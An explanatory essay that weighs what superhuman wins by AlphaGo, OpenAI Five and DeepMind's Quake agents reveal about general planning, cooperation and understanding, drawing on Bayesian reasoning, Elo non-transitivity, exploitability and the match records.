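# How much general cognitive capacity can be inferred from superhuman game play

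## The games, the systems and the claims made for them

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have used games to measure what programs can do. Games have fixed rules and clear results, and strong human players provide a standard of comparison. Between 2016 and 2019, programs beat a leading professional at the board game Go and the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2, and they won more often than strong human players at a team version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Many people, including some of the researchers, took these wins as signs of planning, cooperation or understanding. These words usually refer to general capacities, which work across many tasks and situations. Whether a win is evidence of such a capacity depends on what the game requires and how the program meets those requirements.

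### The three games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a board with 19 lines in each direction. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Human players usually agree at the end which stranded stones are dead and remove them, while some rule sets for computers count every stone as it stands.

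Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a square map with the teams' bases in opposite corners. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a structure in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and gathers gold from weak computer-controlled units ("creeps") to buy items that make the hero stronger. A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so it must guess what the enemy is doing elsewhere. Games last about 45 minutes. A program that acts on every fourth frame makes roughly 20,000 decisions in that time, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

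The Quake game is capture the flag, played in first-person view. Each team tries to take the other's flag while protecting its own, and tagging an opponent sends them back to a starting point. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019, *Capture the Flag*). DeepMind, the AI laboratory that built the agents, used a version in which the map changes from match to match, so memorising a layout does not help.

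### How the programs learn and choose

All of these programs became skilled through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make rewarded actions more likely. Training shapes a policy, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In these systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The systems also produce a value estimate, a prediction of how well the game will go from the current situation. They practice through self-play, in which a system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

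The programs differ most in how they choose a move. Some use tree search, which explicitly explores possible continuations before choosing. Tree search needs a model of the game to compute the position that follows each move. A model-free agent has no built-in model or search procedure. It passes its observation through a network and acts on the output.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combines two neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes a policy network, which selects moves, and a value network, which predicts the winner. The program first trained on thousands of expert games and then played against versions of itself. During a match, the policy network cuts down the number of moves to consider, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, and the value network gives the probability that a position leads to a win. Plaat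 (2026) explains in *Learning to Play* that older chess methods tried every move, whereas Monte Carlo tree search samples moves and deliberately leaves some out.

Each pass of the search starts from the current position and follows one line of play. At every step it takes the move with the highest value of Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n), where Q is the average result of that move in earlier passes, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the move has been tried, and c is a constant. At the end of the line, the program estimates who is winning and uses the estimate to update Q for every move in the line. After many thousands of passes, it plays the move it has tried most. A move with a very low P can still be chosen if its few early tries give good results.

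AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, trained without human games. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to other games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, knowing only the rules, and within 24 hours reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its network guides a search, the search finds better moves than the network would alone, and training adjusts the network to match the search results more closely. The word "general" in the title describes the training method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and none of them could play the other two. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, follows much the same design, and outside researchers can download and test it.

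OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 system, was model-free. Its policy was a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from each step to the next, with about 159 million parameters. Five copies of this network, each with its own memory, controlled the five heroes. Because a Dota team shares its vision, the copies received nearly identical observations of about 16,000 numbers per step, taken from the game software rather than the screen. One extra input marked which hero a copy controlled. Hand-written scripts handled some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items, and the system supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

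The copies cannot send each other messages. According to OpenAI (2018), a setting called "team spirit" governed their teamwork. At 0, each hero's reward depended on its own results, and at 1, on the team's average. OpenAI raised the setting from 0 to 1 during training. The reward counted kills, deaths and wealth as well as victory, because an earlier one-against-one version learned about ten times more slowly from wins and losses alone. The first version of that earlier program beat scripted bots but "got confused against humans", as OpenAI put it, so OpenAI randomly varied the units' health, speed and other properties during training. By the time of its match with the world champions, OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota in ten months, according to OpenAI (2019). It played 80 per cent of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions.

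DeepMind's Quake agents, named FTW for "For The Win", also act without search. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes training 30 of them in parallel. Each agent receives the pixels of its first-person view and outputs game controller actions. Its network works on a fast and a slow timescale and has a separate memory store. For each training match, the researchers drew teammates and opponents of similar skill from the population, so each agent had to play with many partners, not only copies of itself.

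Because a win or a loss comes only once per match, each FTW agent also had an internal reward, which weighted the points the game awards for events such as capturing a flag. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to increase that reward. Meanwhile, a slower process replaced weak agents with altered copies of better ones, which tuned the weights towards winning. In its 2019 announcement, DeepMind described the agents as learning from "a single reinforcement signal per match", which leaves out the game points.

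### What people said at the time

Some observers called AlphaGo creative because of a single move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the decade. "It's a creative move," said the commentator Michael Redmond, according to the blog post *Our creative, beautiful, unpredictable machines*. Lee, who lost the match 4–1, said that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw the move, and concluded, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a survey of what researchers and journalists said about such matches, cites a Washington Post article in which one expert found the move creative and another credited clever programming.

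The developers were more careful at first. After the match Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote in a post for Google, the laboratory's owner, that commentators had noted "creative" moves. He added that "we're still a long way from" a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Google DeepMind itself now calls move 37 "pivotal and creative". David Silver, who led the research, went further and attributed the move to AlphaGo's "own process of introspection and analysis", in a remark quoted by the Prindle Institute.

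Hassabis put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000. (Canaan and colleagues repeat a figure from Wired of close to one in ten million.) Hassabis's estimate describes how rare the move is among people, not how the program found it. The program searched ahead until the results of an unlikely move outweighed its low starting probability.

OpenAI made the boldest claim for its own Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five. In June 2018, when the program had only begun to beat amateur teams, OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning "can yield long-term planning with large but achievable scale". It had expected such a long game to require new methods. OpenAI's argument rested largely on how much weight training gives to future rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its value, where γ is just below 1. OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which stretched the time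 over which a reward loses half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. The program also gave up early gold in exchange for control of the map, as professionals do. Berner and colleagues later reported that further training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes produced agents that won more games than those trained with a horizon of three minutes.

These results show that training could connect an action with a reward several minutes later, but not that the network predicts future events while it plays. A policy can learn to favour the right action in a given situation without predicting what will follow, because that action led to rewards in millions of earlier games. "Planning" in the 2018 announcement therefore means something weaker than most readers would assume.

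The press made stronger claims about cooperation than the developers did. MIT Technology Review's *A team of AI algorithms just crushed humans* (2018) described "algorithms capable of collaboration and teamwork", and Bill Gates tweeted that the victory "required teamwork and collaboration", according to MMOBomb's *AI Teams Can Beat Humans At Dota 2, Impressing Bill Gates*. Greg Brockman of OpenAI encouraged this reading, though, telling MIT Technology Review that collaboration "can emerge very naturally out of the incentives". The following year OpenAI more modestly described the program as having "a rudimentary ability to be a teammate with humans". This ability surprised the developers because the program had trained only with copies of itself.

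In the technical paper, Berner and colleagues were even more cautious. They wrote that a win over the world champions "does not prove a broad understanding" of the challenges that human players can present, so they opened the system to the public for four days. They also credited the program with a "very finely-tuned understanding" of when a badly wounded hero should attack. In that passage, "understanding" means good judgment in a situation that came up constantly in training.

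With Quake the pattern reversed, and the largest claims were in the paper itself. Jaderberg and colleagues end their abstract by saying that the results bring researchers "closer to the goal of human-level intelligence". They also report "the spontaneous emergence of these concepts purely through RL-based training" (RL is reinforcement learning). These concepts were 200 yes-or-no facts about the game, such as whether the agent holds the flag. The researchers counted an agent as knowing a fact if a simple statistical model could predict that fact from the network's internal activity. The 2019 announcement summarized this finding for the public by saying that the agents "effectively develop an intuition for CTF" (capture the flag).

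The Quake paper also concluded from matches with mixed teams that the agents could cooperate with "never seen before teammates, such as humans". PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* reported this as "Machines, it seems, can cooperate", but warned in the next sentence that mastery of a video game may not carry over to other uses. It also cited Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, who said that the agents were not really collaborating as humans do, since each one responds separately to what it observes, while people can talk to each other.

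### What the claims would mean if true

Planning is choosing actions by working out and comparing their future consequences. AlphaGo's design is enough to establish that it does this, because its designers wrote the search procedure and supplied the rules of Go for the search to use. How widely it can plan is still an open question, but the procedure cannot plan anything for which it lacks a model, such as a trip across town. Nothing in the design of OpenAI Five or the FTW agents compares futures, so saying that they plan means saying that training produced a process inside the network that does. An agent with that ability should be able to drop a habit that has always worked when the present situation makes its consequences bad, even if it has never met that situation before.

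Cooperation means reaching a shared goal with partners, including partners one has not trained with. Unfamiliar partners are especially important in judging OpenAI Five, because five copies of one network with nearly the same inputs can coordinate through shared habits. If the system can cooperate in this sense, it should also do well with a partner whose habits differ, and adjust when the partner does something unexpected. Conversation, which Riedl raises, is a different test. Strangers can carry a sofa down a staircase together with hardly a word, so the lack of a message channel does not rule out cooperation.

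Understanding a game means grasping its regularities well enough to give right answers in situations unlike those seen in training. Someone who understands capture in Go, for example, can count the liberties of a group of any shape. A network with a readable signal for "my flag is gone" still lacks this kind of understanding if the signal stops being accurate or useful in strange situations. The Quake paper's claim of emergent concepts is therefore narrower than a claim of understanding, though a reader of the abstract could easily miss the difference.

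### The chess precedent

People had already drawn a similar inference about chess, and it failed. *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", which might say that they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. In 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. It searched up to 330 million positions per second and scored them with about 8,000 features specific to chess (*Search in Imperfect Information Games*, 2021). The computer scientist Ernest Davis had written after an earlier match, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher,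 Bach*, that Deep Blue could not state what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that it is a mistake to infer general ability from a specific skill. Humans use general abilities to play chess, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general", and a program can take shortcuts that no person could. The usual reply is that critics keep changing the standard. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) observes that as soon as a program solves a problem, people decide that the problem never needed intelligence. The complaint is fair against anyone who redefines intelligence after each defeat, but it does not rescue the predictions about chess, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, however intelligence is defined.

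Experts wrote Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand, whereas the later programs AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and the FTW agents acquired most of their skill through play. This difference could matter. Public discussion of AlphaGo and its successors focused on it, according to Canaan and colleagues, and the reduced role of human expertise made the programs seem more general. The contrast predates Deep Blue's victory. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, an IBM program that played only backgammon, learned through self-play to compete with some of the best players in the world. The analyst Kit Woolsey called it "smart", unlike the "dumb" chess programs that merely calculated faster than people, and believed that it learned "pretty much the same way humans do".

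## What winning can show in principle

Woolsey inferred from TD-Gammon's strong play that a humanlike process was behind it. This kind of inference works only if programs with the capacity in question, such as planning, are more likely to win than programs without it. The more likely they are to win, compared with programs that lack the capacity, the stronger the evidence a win provides.

### How far a win should move an opinion

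Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts this in numbers. Write C for "the program has the capacity" and W for "the program wins". Then

P(C | W) = P(W | C)·P(C) / [P(W | C)·P(C) + P(W | not C)·P(not C)].

Success at a task is stronger evidence of an ability when a program without that ability is less likely to succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks it 10 per cent likely that a Go program has a general ability to plan. The observer also believes that a program with this ability would win a match with probability 0.9, and a program without it with probability 0.6. After a win, the observer's estimate should rise to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14 per cent. If the program instead passed a test that programs with the ability pass with probability 0.9 and programs without it pass with probability 0.1, the estimate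 should rise from 10 to 50 per cent.

A long winning streak can add little evidence of the capacity beyond what a single win provides. If 60 per cent of programs without the capacity have some other method that nearly always wins, then five wins in a row are almost as likely among such programs as one win. The streak rules out luck and so establishes skill, but it does not show whether that skill comes from the capacity or from another method.

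### Why training weakens the evidence

A person without general abilities would have almost no chance of becoming a champion. As the AI researcher François Chollet explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things.

A program need not acquire its skill in this way. Chollet describes two ways developers can produce skill without general abilities. They can build in knowledge of the game, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or supply practically unlimited practice, as OpenAI did with 45,000 years' worth of Dota. Practice on that scale can make strong players of many kinds of learning system, including some with no general capacity, so a win that follows it is weaker evidence of that capacity.

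Chollet's extreme case is a kind of lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one and returns the stored action. Adding entries doesn't improve how the table judges similarity, but Chollet argues that with enough of them it could master any video game, because developers can generate as much data as they like. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give a less extreme warning from vision research. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, they distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. Earlier work had suggested that feedback mechanisms were necessary for certain visual reasoning tasks, but they might not be.

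### The case for the generous reading

The lookup table, however, is a poor model of a Go program, and the best argument for a generous reading starts there. Go has approximately 10^172 possible states, according to Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. A program that had stored a billion positions every second since the Big Bang would hold about one in 10^145 of them. Most of these states would never come up between sensible players, but a serious game still soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. AlphaGo must therefore have chosen good moves in positions absent from its training.

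A policy also could not win by relying on crude similarity between boards, because moving one stone by one point can kill a group of twenty, so two boards that look nearly the same may require opposite moves. It has to sort positions by what matters in Go, such as liberties and eyes, or by something that usually goes along with it. Search makes this less demanding by looking ahead, but it still relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches.

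This argument shows that the program is not reciting memorised answers. A win is also close to conclusive evidence that the program can answer well in new positions of the usual kind, because a program that could not would almost never beat a professional. Planning and understanding, in the general sense, require more. Chollet distinguishes local generalization, which covers new cases from a familiar range, from broad generalization, which extends to situations the developers could not foresee. Positions in a match between strong players are new, but most resemble those that arise in self-play. A program could therefore win the match with features that classify ordinary positions correctly but fail in unusual ones.

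### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

If practice can produce skill, one way to infer intelligence from skill is to take the practice into account. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much generalization the tasks demand. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

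The formal version separates the learning system from its product. In a training phase, the system generates a "skill program" for a task. An evaluation phase then tests the finished program on new situations from the same task. Chollet's own example is a training algorithm for games, which counts as the intelligent system, while the network it produces for one game is merely a skill program. By this definition, Lee Sedol played against a skill program. Any credit for intelligence would belong to DeepMind's training procedure, and to assess it one would have to know how much knowledge of Go the developers built in, how many games it used, and how well it copes with tasks they did not prepare it for. (ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark made up of unfamiliar games, addresses the last of these.)

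In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposed definition of intelligence, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more. The doubt matters for game programs because inefficient learning would not show that the finished network lacked general capacity. A system might need an enormous amount of experience to develop an ability to plan and then plan well everywhere.

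The definition also leaves some choices to whoever applies it. Chollet admits that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective", and that the line between knowing things and knowing how to learn is partly a matter of judgment. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AlphaGo's training and still score it differently.

### Measuring performance across many environments

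An older proposal disregards how a system came by its skill and measures how widely the skill extends. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, which Legg and Hutter regard as part of intelligent behaviour.

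Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue. Its expected reward in chess is very high, but chess carries little weight in the sum, and Deep Blue does badly in everything else. They rank it below a simple agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because such an agent can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. If the shortest description of Go took 100 bits, an agent that went from getting no reward at Go to getting the maximum would add only 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), to a score that lies between 0 and 1. Success when the environment changes would affect the score more. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

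No one can calculate this score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". The weights are also disputed. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which offers a different way of comparing agents, objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

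The most damaging objection comes from one of the measure's inventors. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine that runs it. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this choice can decide the result. In one of their examples, a single environment carries 0.999 of the total weight, and the agent's first action there leads either to full reward forever or to none, so that action fixes almost the whole score. They also prove that for any policy a computer can carry out, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The same method could make Go count for nearly everything. A single game therefore has a low weight only if the chosen language does not favour it, which is a reasonable condition for anyone who wants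 to measure a general capacity.

### Ratings and rock-paper-scissors

In practice, developers usually report the strength of a game program as an Elo rating, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the predicted probability that i beats j is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

A 400-point rating lead corresponds to a win probability of about 91 per cent. After each game, a player's rating changes by K·(S − p), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the player's predicted win probability, and K is a constant such as 16 or 32 (unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity).

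The formula ranks all players on a single scale, so if A is rated above B and B above C, A must be the favourite against C. Games that break this rule, such as rock-paper-scissors, are called non-transitive. Suppose one player always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Each beats one of the others and loses to the third, so all three end up with the same rating, and the formula predicts an even contest in every pairing. But paper beats rock every time, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. No other ratings would work, because paper would have to be rated above rock, rock above scissors, and scissors above paper.

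Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern among real Go programs. They compared two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network, with another program, Zen:

| Pairing | Share of games won by the first | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| Policy version against Zen | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Zen against value version | 0.6 | 0.42 |

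Each of the three programs beats the next in a circle, and Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites evidence of such non-transitive results in human chess as well. According to *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022), the team version of Elo from the Quake study is also suitable only for transitive games.

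A player's rating depends partly on the pool of opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues note that adding many copies of an agent that a program beats can inflate the program's rating. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) illustrates a related problem with average scores in a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Rock ranks first if all opponents count equally, but scissors ranks first if most of the population plays something close to paper. A superhuman rating therefore means that a program does better than people against the kinds of opponents in the pool, and its results may be very different against a new kind.

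### The best possible opponent

Exploitability does not depend on a pool, because it measures how a policy does against the worst opponent it could meet. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for games between two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The value of the game, v*, is the average result that a player can guarantee with the best possible policy. The best response to a fixed policy π, written b(π), is the opposing policy that leaves π with the lowest average result. The difference is

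δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)),

and the exploitability is the average of δ over the two seats. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to paper and has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses each option at random a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, although this player does not beat anyone on average either.

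A head-to-head match can badly understate how exploitable a player is. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a very small form of poker, and it lost to a much stronger program by an average of 0.72. Its best possible opponents would have won about 2.4 from it on average, slightly more than they could win from a player who acted at random.

Nobody can compute exploitability for Go, because it requires a complete pass through the tree of possible games. That is barely feasible for a form of poker with about 10^14 decision points and infeasible for Go, which has about 10^170. Exploitability would also be a blunt measure. A strong chess program with one line of play that always loses is as exploitable as a program that resigns at once, since the best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest training an opponent against the program and recording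 how much training the opponent needs before it can win. If the opponent wins, the program certainly has a weakness, but if it fails, a better opponent might still exist.

In theory, self-play should remove these weaknesses. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player learns the best reply to the average of all its earlier strategies. It starts with rock, moves to paper, and later moves to scissors as paper becomes more common in its history. The average approaches one third of each, which no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge in this way to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone. In games like these, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy.

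Practical self-play lacks that guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that learns only to beat its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, even though each version beats the one before. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play relies on the assumption that beating the last version means beating all the earlier ones. Developers reduce the risk by having the player face older versions too, as OpenAI did in a fifth of its training games, or by training a varied population, as DeepMind did for Quake. But their networks learn only approximate best replies, training is finite, and a weakness that no training opponent attacks causes no losses to learn from.

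There was still good reason to expect cycles to matter little at the highest level. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the strategies in a game to a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle, where players of similar skill have styles that counter each other, and narrow at the upper end, where skill decides most games. If strong play is nearly transitive, a program that beats the best players should also beat almost everyone else.

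Czarnecki and colleagues proved that long games contain enormous cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Their proof gives each strategy a number, which the player signals to the opponent through early moves. Both players then play to win or to lose according to a fixed table, which can produce any pattern of results, including one huge cycle. Half a Go board has room for a signal of about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. People would hardly ever play these strategies, since they are not particularly designed to win.

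The narrow upper end, by contrast, is a hypothesis. Czarnecki and colleagues tested it by sampling strategies from nine games and found the expected shape. Most of the strategies were search programs of varying depth. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in chess results. But the Go test used a 3×3 board, and even there the strongest group contained several styles. The sampling is a bigger problem, because a sample of search programs that try to win, or even to lose, is unlikely to include a strange strategy that works against one network. Wang and colleagues later found such strategies against KataGo, which lost to programs that amateurs could beat.

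### Performance and competence

A defeat of this kind does not show that the program has no relevant capacity. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested, a distinction borrowed from the study of language and child development. Critics of game-playing programs stress that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Systems with similar competence can also behave differently, because something unrelated, such as poor motor control or a lack of memory, impairs the performance of one of them.

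Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists show them objects that appear to float, they stare longer than they do at supported objects, as if surprised. This test requires no skill with the hands. In other cases, the failure persists after such an obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing capacity than the failure to speak.

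Bayes' rule applies to failures as well as wins. In the earlier Go example, capable programs lose one time in ten and programs without the capacity lose four times in ten, so a loss would lower the observer's probability that the program has the capacity from 10 per cent to just under 3 per cent. If a severe time limit made capable programs lose three times in ten and left the other rate unchanged, the same loss would lower it only to about 8 per cent. A failure is therefore the strongest evidence against a capacity after researchers have ruled out such obstacles.

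Human performance needs to be interpreted with the same care. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Strong Go players also overlook captures, and nobody concludes that they do not understand the game. Human players can also face obstacles of their own, so a Quake team that loses to the FTW agents may have worse teamwork or may only be slower at the controls.

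## What the matches against people measured

A player can win through better decisions, faster reactions, more accurate aim or easier access to information. Only better decisions are evidence of planning, cooperation or understanding. The other three hardly matter in Go, because players take turns and both see the whole board. Dota 2 and Quake run in real time, so it is much harder to tell why a program won.

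### Go

Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind's Go programs lost only one formal game to a professional.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, the European champion | 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Leading professionals, online | 60–0 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | 3–0 |
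| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | The version that beat Lee | 100–0 |

An assistant placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in the match with Lee, so physical skill gave neither side an advantage. The online games allowed little time per move, which favours a computer because it can examine far more continuations than a person in 30 seconds. But Lee had two hours of thinking time per game and Ke had three, so time pressure does not explain the results. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. But the game may not have been close, because AlphaGo's training rewarded winning by any margin, and the program often gave up points to make a win safer.

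Lee won the fourth game of his match after playing a 78th move to which AlphaGo's policy network had given a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The search spends few passes on moves with such low probabilities, so AlphaGo had barely examined how to answer this one, and it replied with a mistake. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo's value network still gave it about a 70 per cent chance of winning at that point, and the estimate fell sharply only eight moves later. One game cannot show how common such positions are, but the 60 online wins suggest that they had become rare by the end of 2016, at least against people who were simply trying to play well.

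AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, but it never played a public match against a professional. The belief that it was stronger than any person was therefore an inference from those two results. Such an inference can fail, because a player who beats the winner of a match might still lose to the loser. But few people doubted that AlphaGo Zero would also have beaten Lee, because its margin was so large and the two programs were similar in design.

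In Go, then, the programs won by choosing better moves.

### Dota 2 before and after The International

OpenAI Five's record is more mixed. Berner and colleagues list its games against strong teams, which include five losses, all in August 2018.

| Date | Opponents | Games won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
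| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

The first team in the table ranked in the top 0.05 per cent of players, and four of its members had played professionally, according to OpenAI (2018). The program lost the third game after the audience deliberately gave it a poor set of heroes.

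The games of 22 and 23 August took place at The International, the yearly world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes tougher conditions than in early August. The opponents were much better, a third party chose the heroes, and OpenAI lifted the last major restriction on normal play. OpenAI still judged that the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. Against paiN Gaming, one of the 18 best teams in the world, it recovered from a poor start but then lost to what OpenAI called "various high-level strategic pushes". PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* explained that repeatedly killing weak support heroes matters less than earning gold. Both human teams also amused themselves by trapping the program's heroes where they could not escape.

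These losses help to separate the possible causes of the later wins. In August 2018 the program already read the game data directly and received information about every visible unit at once, but it still lost to top professionals. It then won 12 games in a row against professional teams, ending with the two against OG, the reigning champions. OpenAI attributed the change to training with eight times as much computation, as the program's experience grew from about 10,000 to 45,000 years of play. The April version won 99.9 per cent of its games against the August version, although both played on a newer release of Dota that favoured the April version. Better decisions probably account for much of this improvement, but the extra training could also have refined how the heroes moved and timed their attacks.

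OG was the champion but no longer the strongest team, and the AI researcher Alex Irpan noted that one ranking put it 11th at the time. He thought this made little difference, because the program had already beaten other professional teams and would probably beat the rest with more training. It matters more that the match lasted only two games, which gave OG almost no time to learn how the program played. OG's captain, N0tail, said afterwards that his team would certainly win one game out of five, and that over 50 games "we'd start winning very very reliably". Players had more time to learn in the four-day public trial that followed.

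### How equal the Dota match was

GosuGamers' *OpenAI next TI champions* described the OG series as a show match with altered rules and hero selection. The most important change limited both teams to the 17 heroes that OpenAI Five supported. The match also excluded several items that let a player control more than one unit.

A small hero pool changes the draft, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes before the game. Professional teams treat the draft as a major part of strategy. With 17 heroes, there are only 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five, so OpenAI had the network estimate its chance of winning from the opening moments of every matchup. A separate program then chose the hero that gave the best chance of winning if the opponent also chose well. In the first game against OG, the estimate rose from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent after OG's first choice, and OG's next two choices raised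 it further. The predictor had learned from games in which the program played both sides, so its figures may not be accurate for a match against people. If they are roughly right, OpenAI Five had a clear advantage before the game began. With all 117 heroes, there would be about 2 × 10^16 matchups, too many to evaluate one by one, and, as Irpan pointed out, OpenAI would have needed another method.

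It is unclear how well the program would have played with more heroes. Berner and colleagues found that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20 per cent slower than with 17, and they guessed that a full training run would show a similar delay. But when OpenAI tried training the program with up to 25 heroes during the project, after several weeks it played the new ones at about the level of the top 5 per cent of players, short of professional standard. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small or that the program needed more time to learn the new heroes.

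Besides buying items, the hand-written scripts chose which abilities each hero improved and which items it kept ready for use, and they controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. Any foresight in the sequence of purchases therefore came from the people who wrote the scripts. The scripts could also be a handicap, because a fixed shopping list does not change with what the enemy is doing. Berner and colleagues believed that the program would eventually have played better without the scripts.

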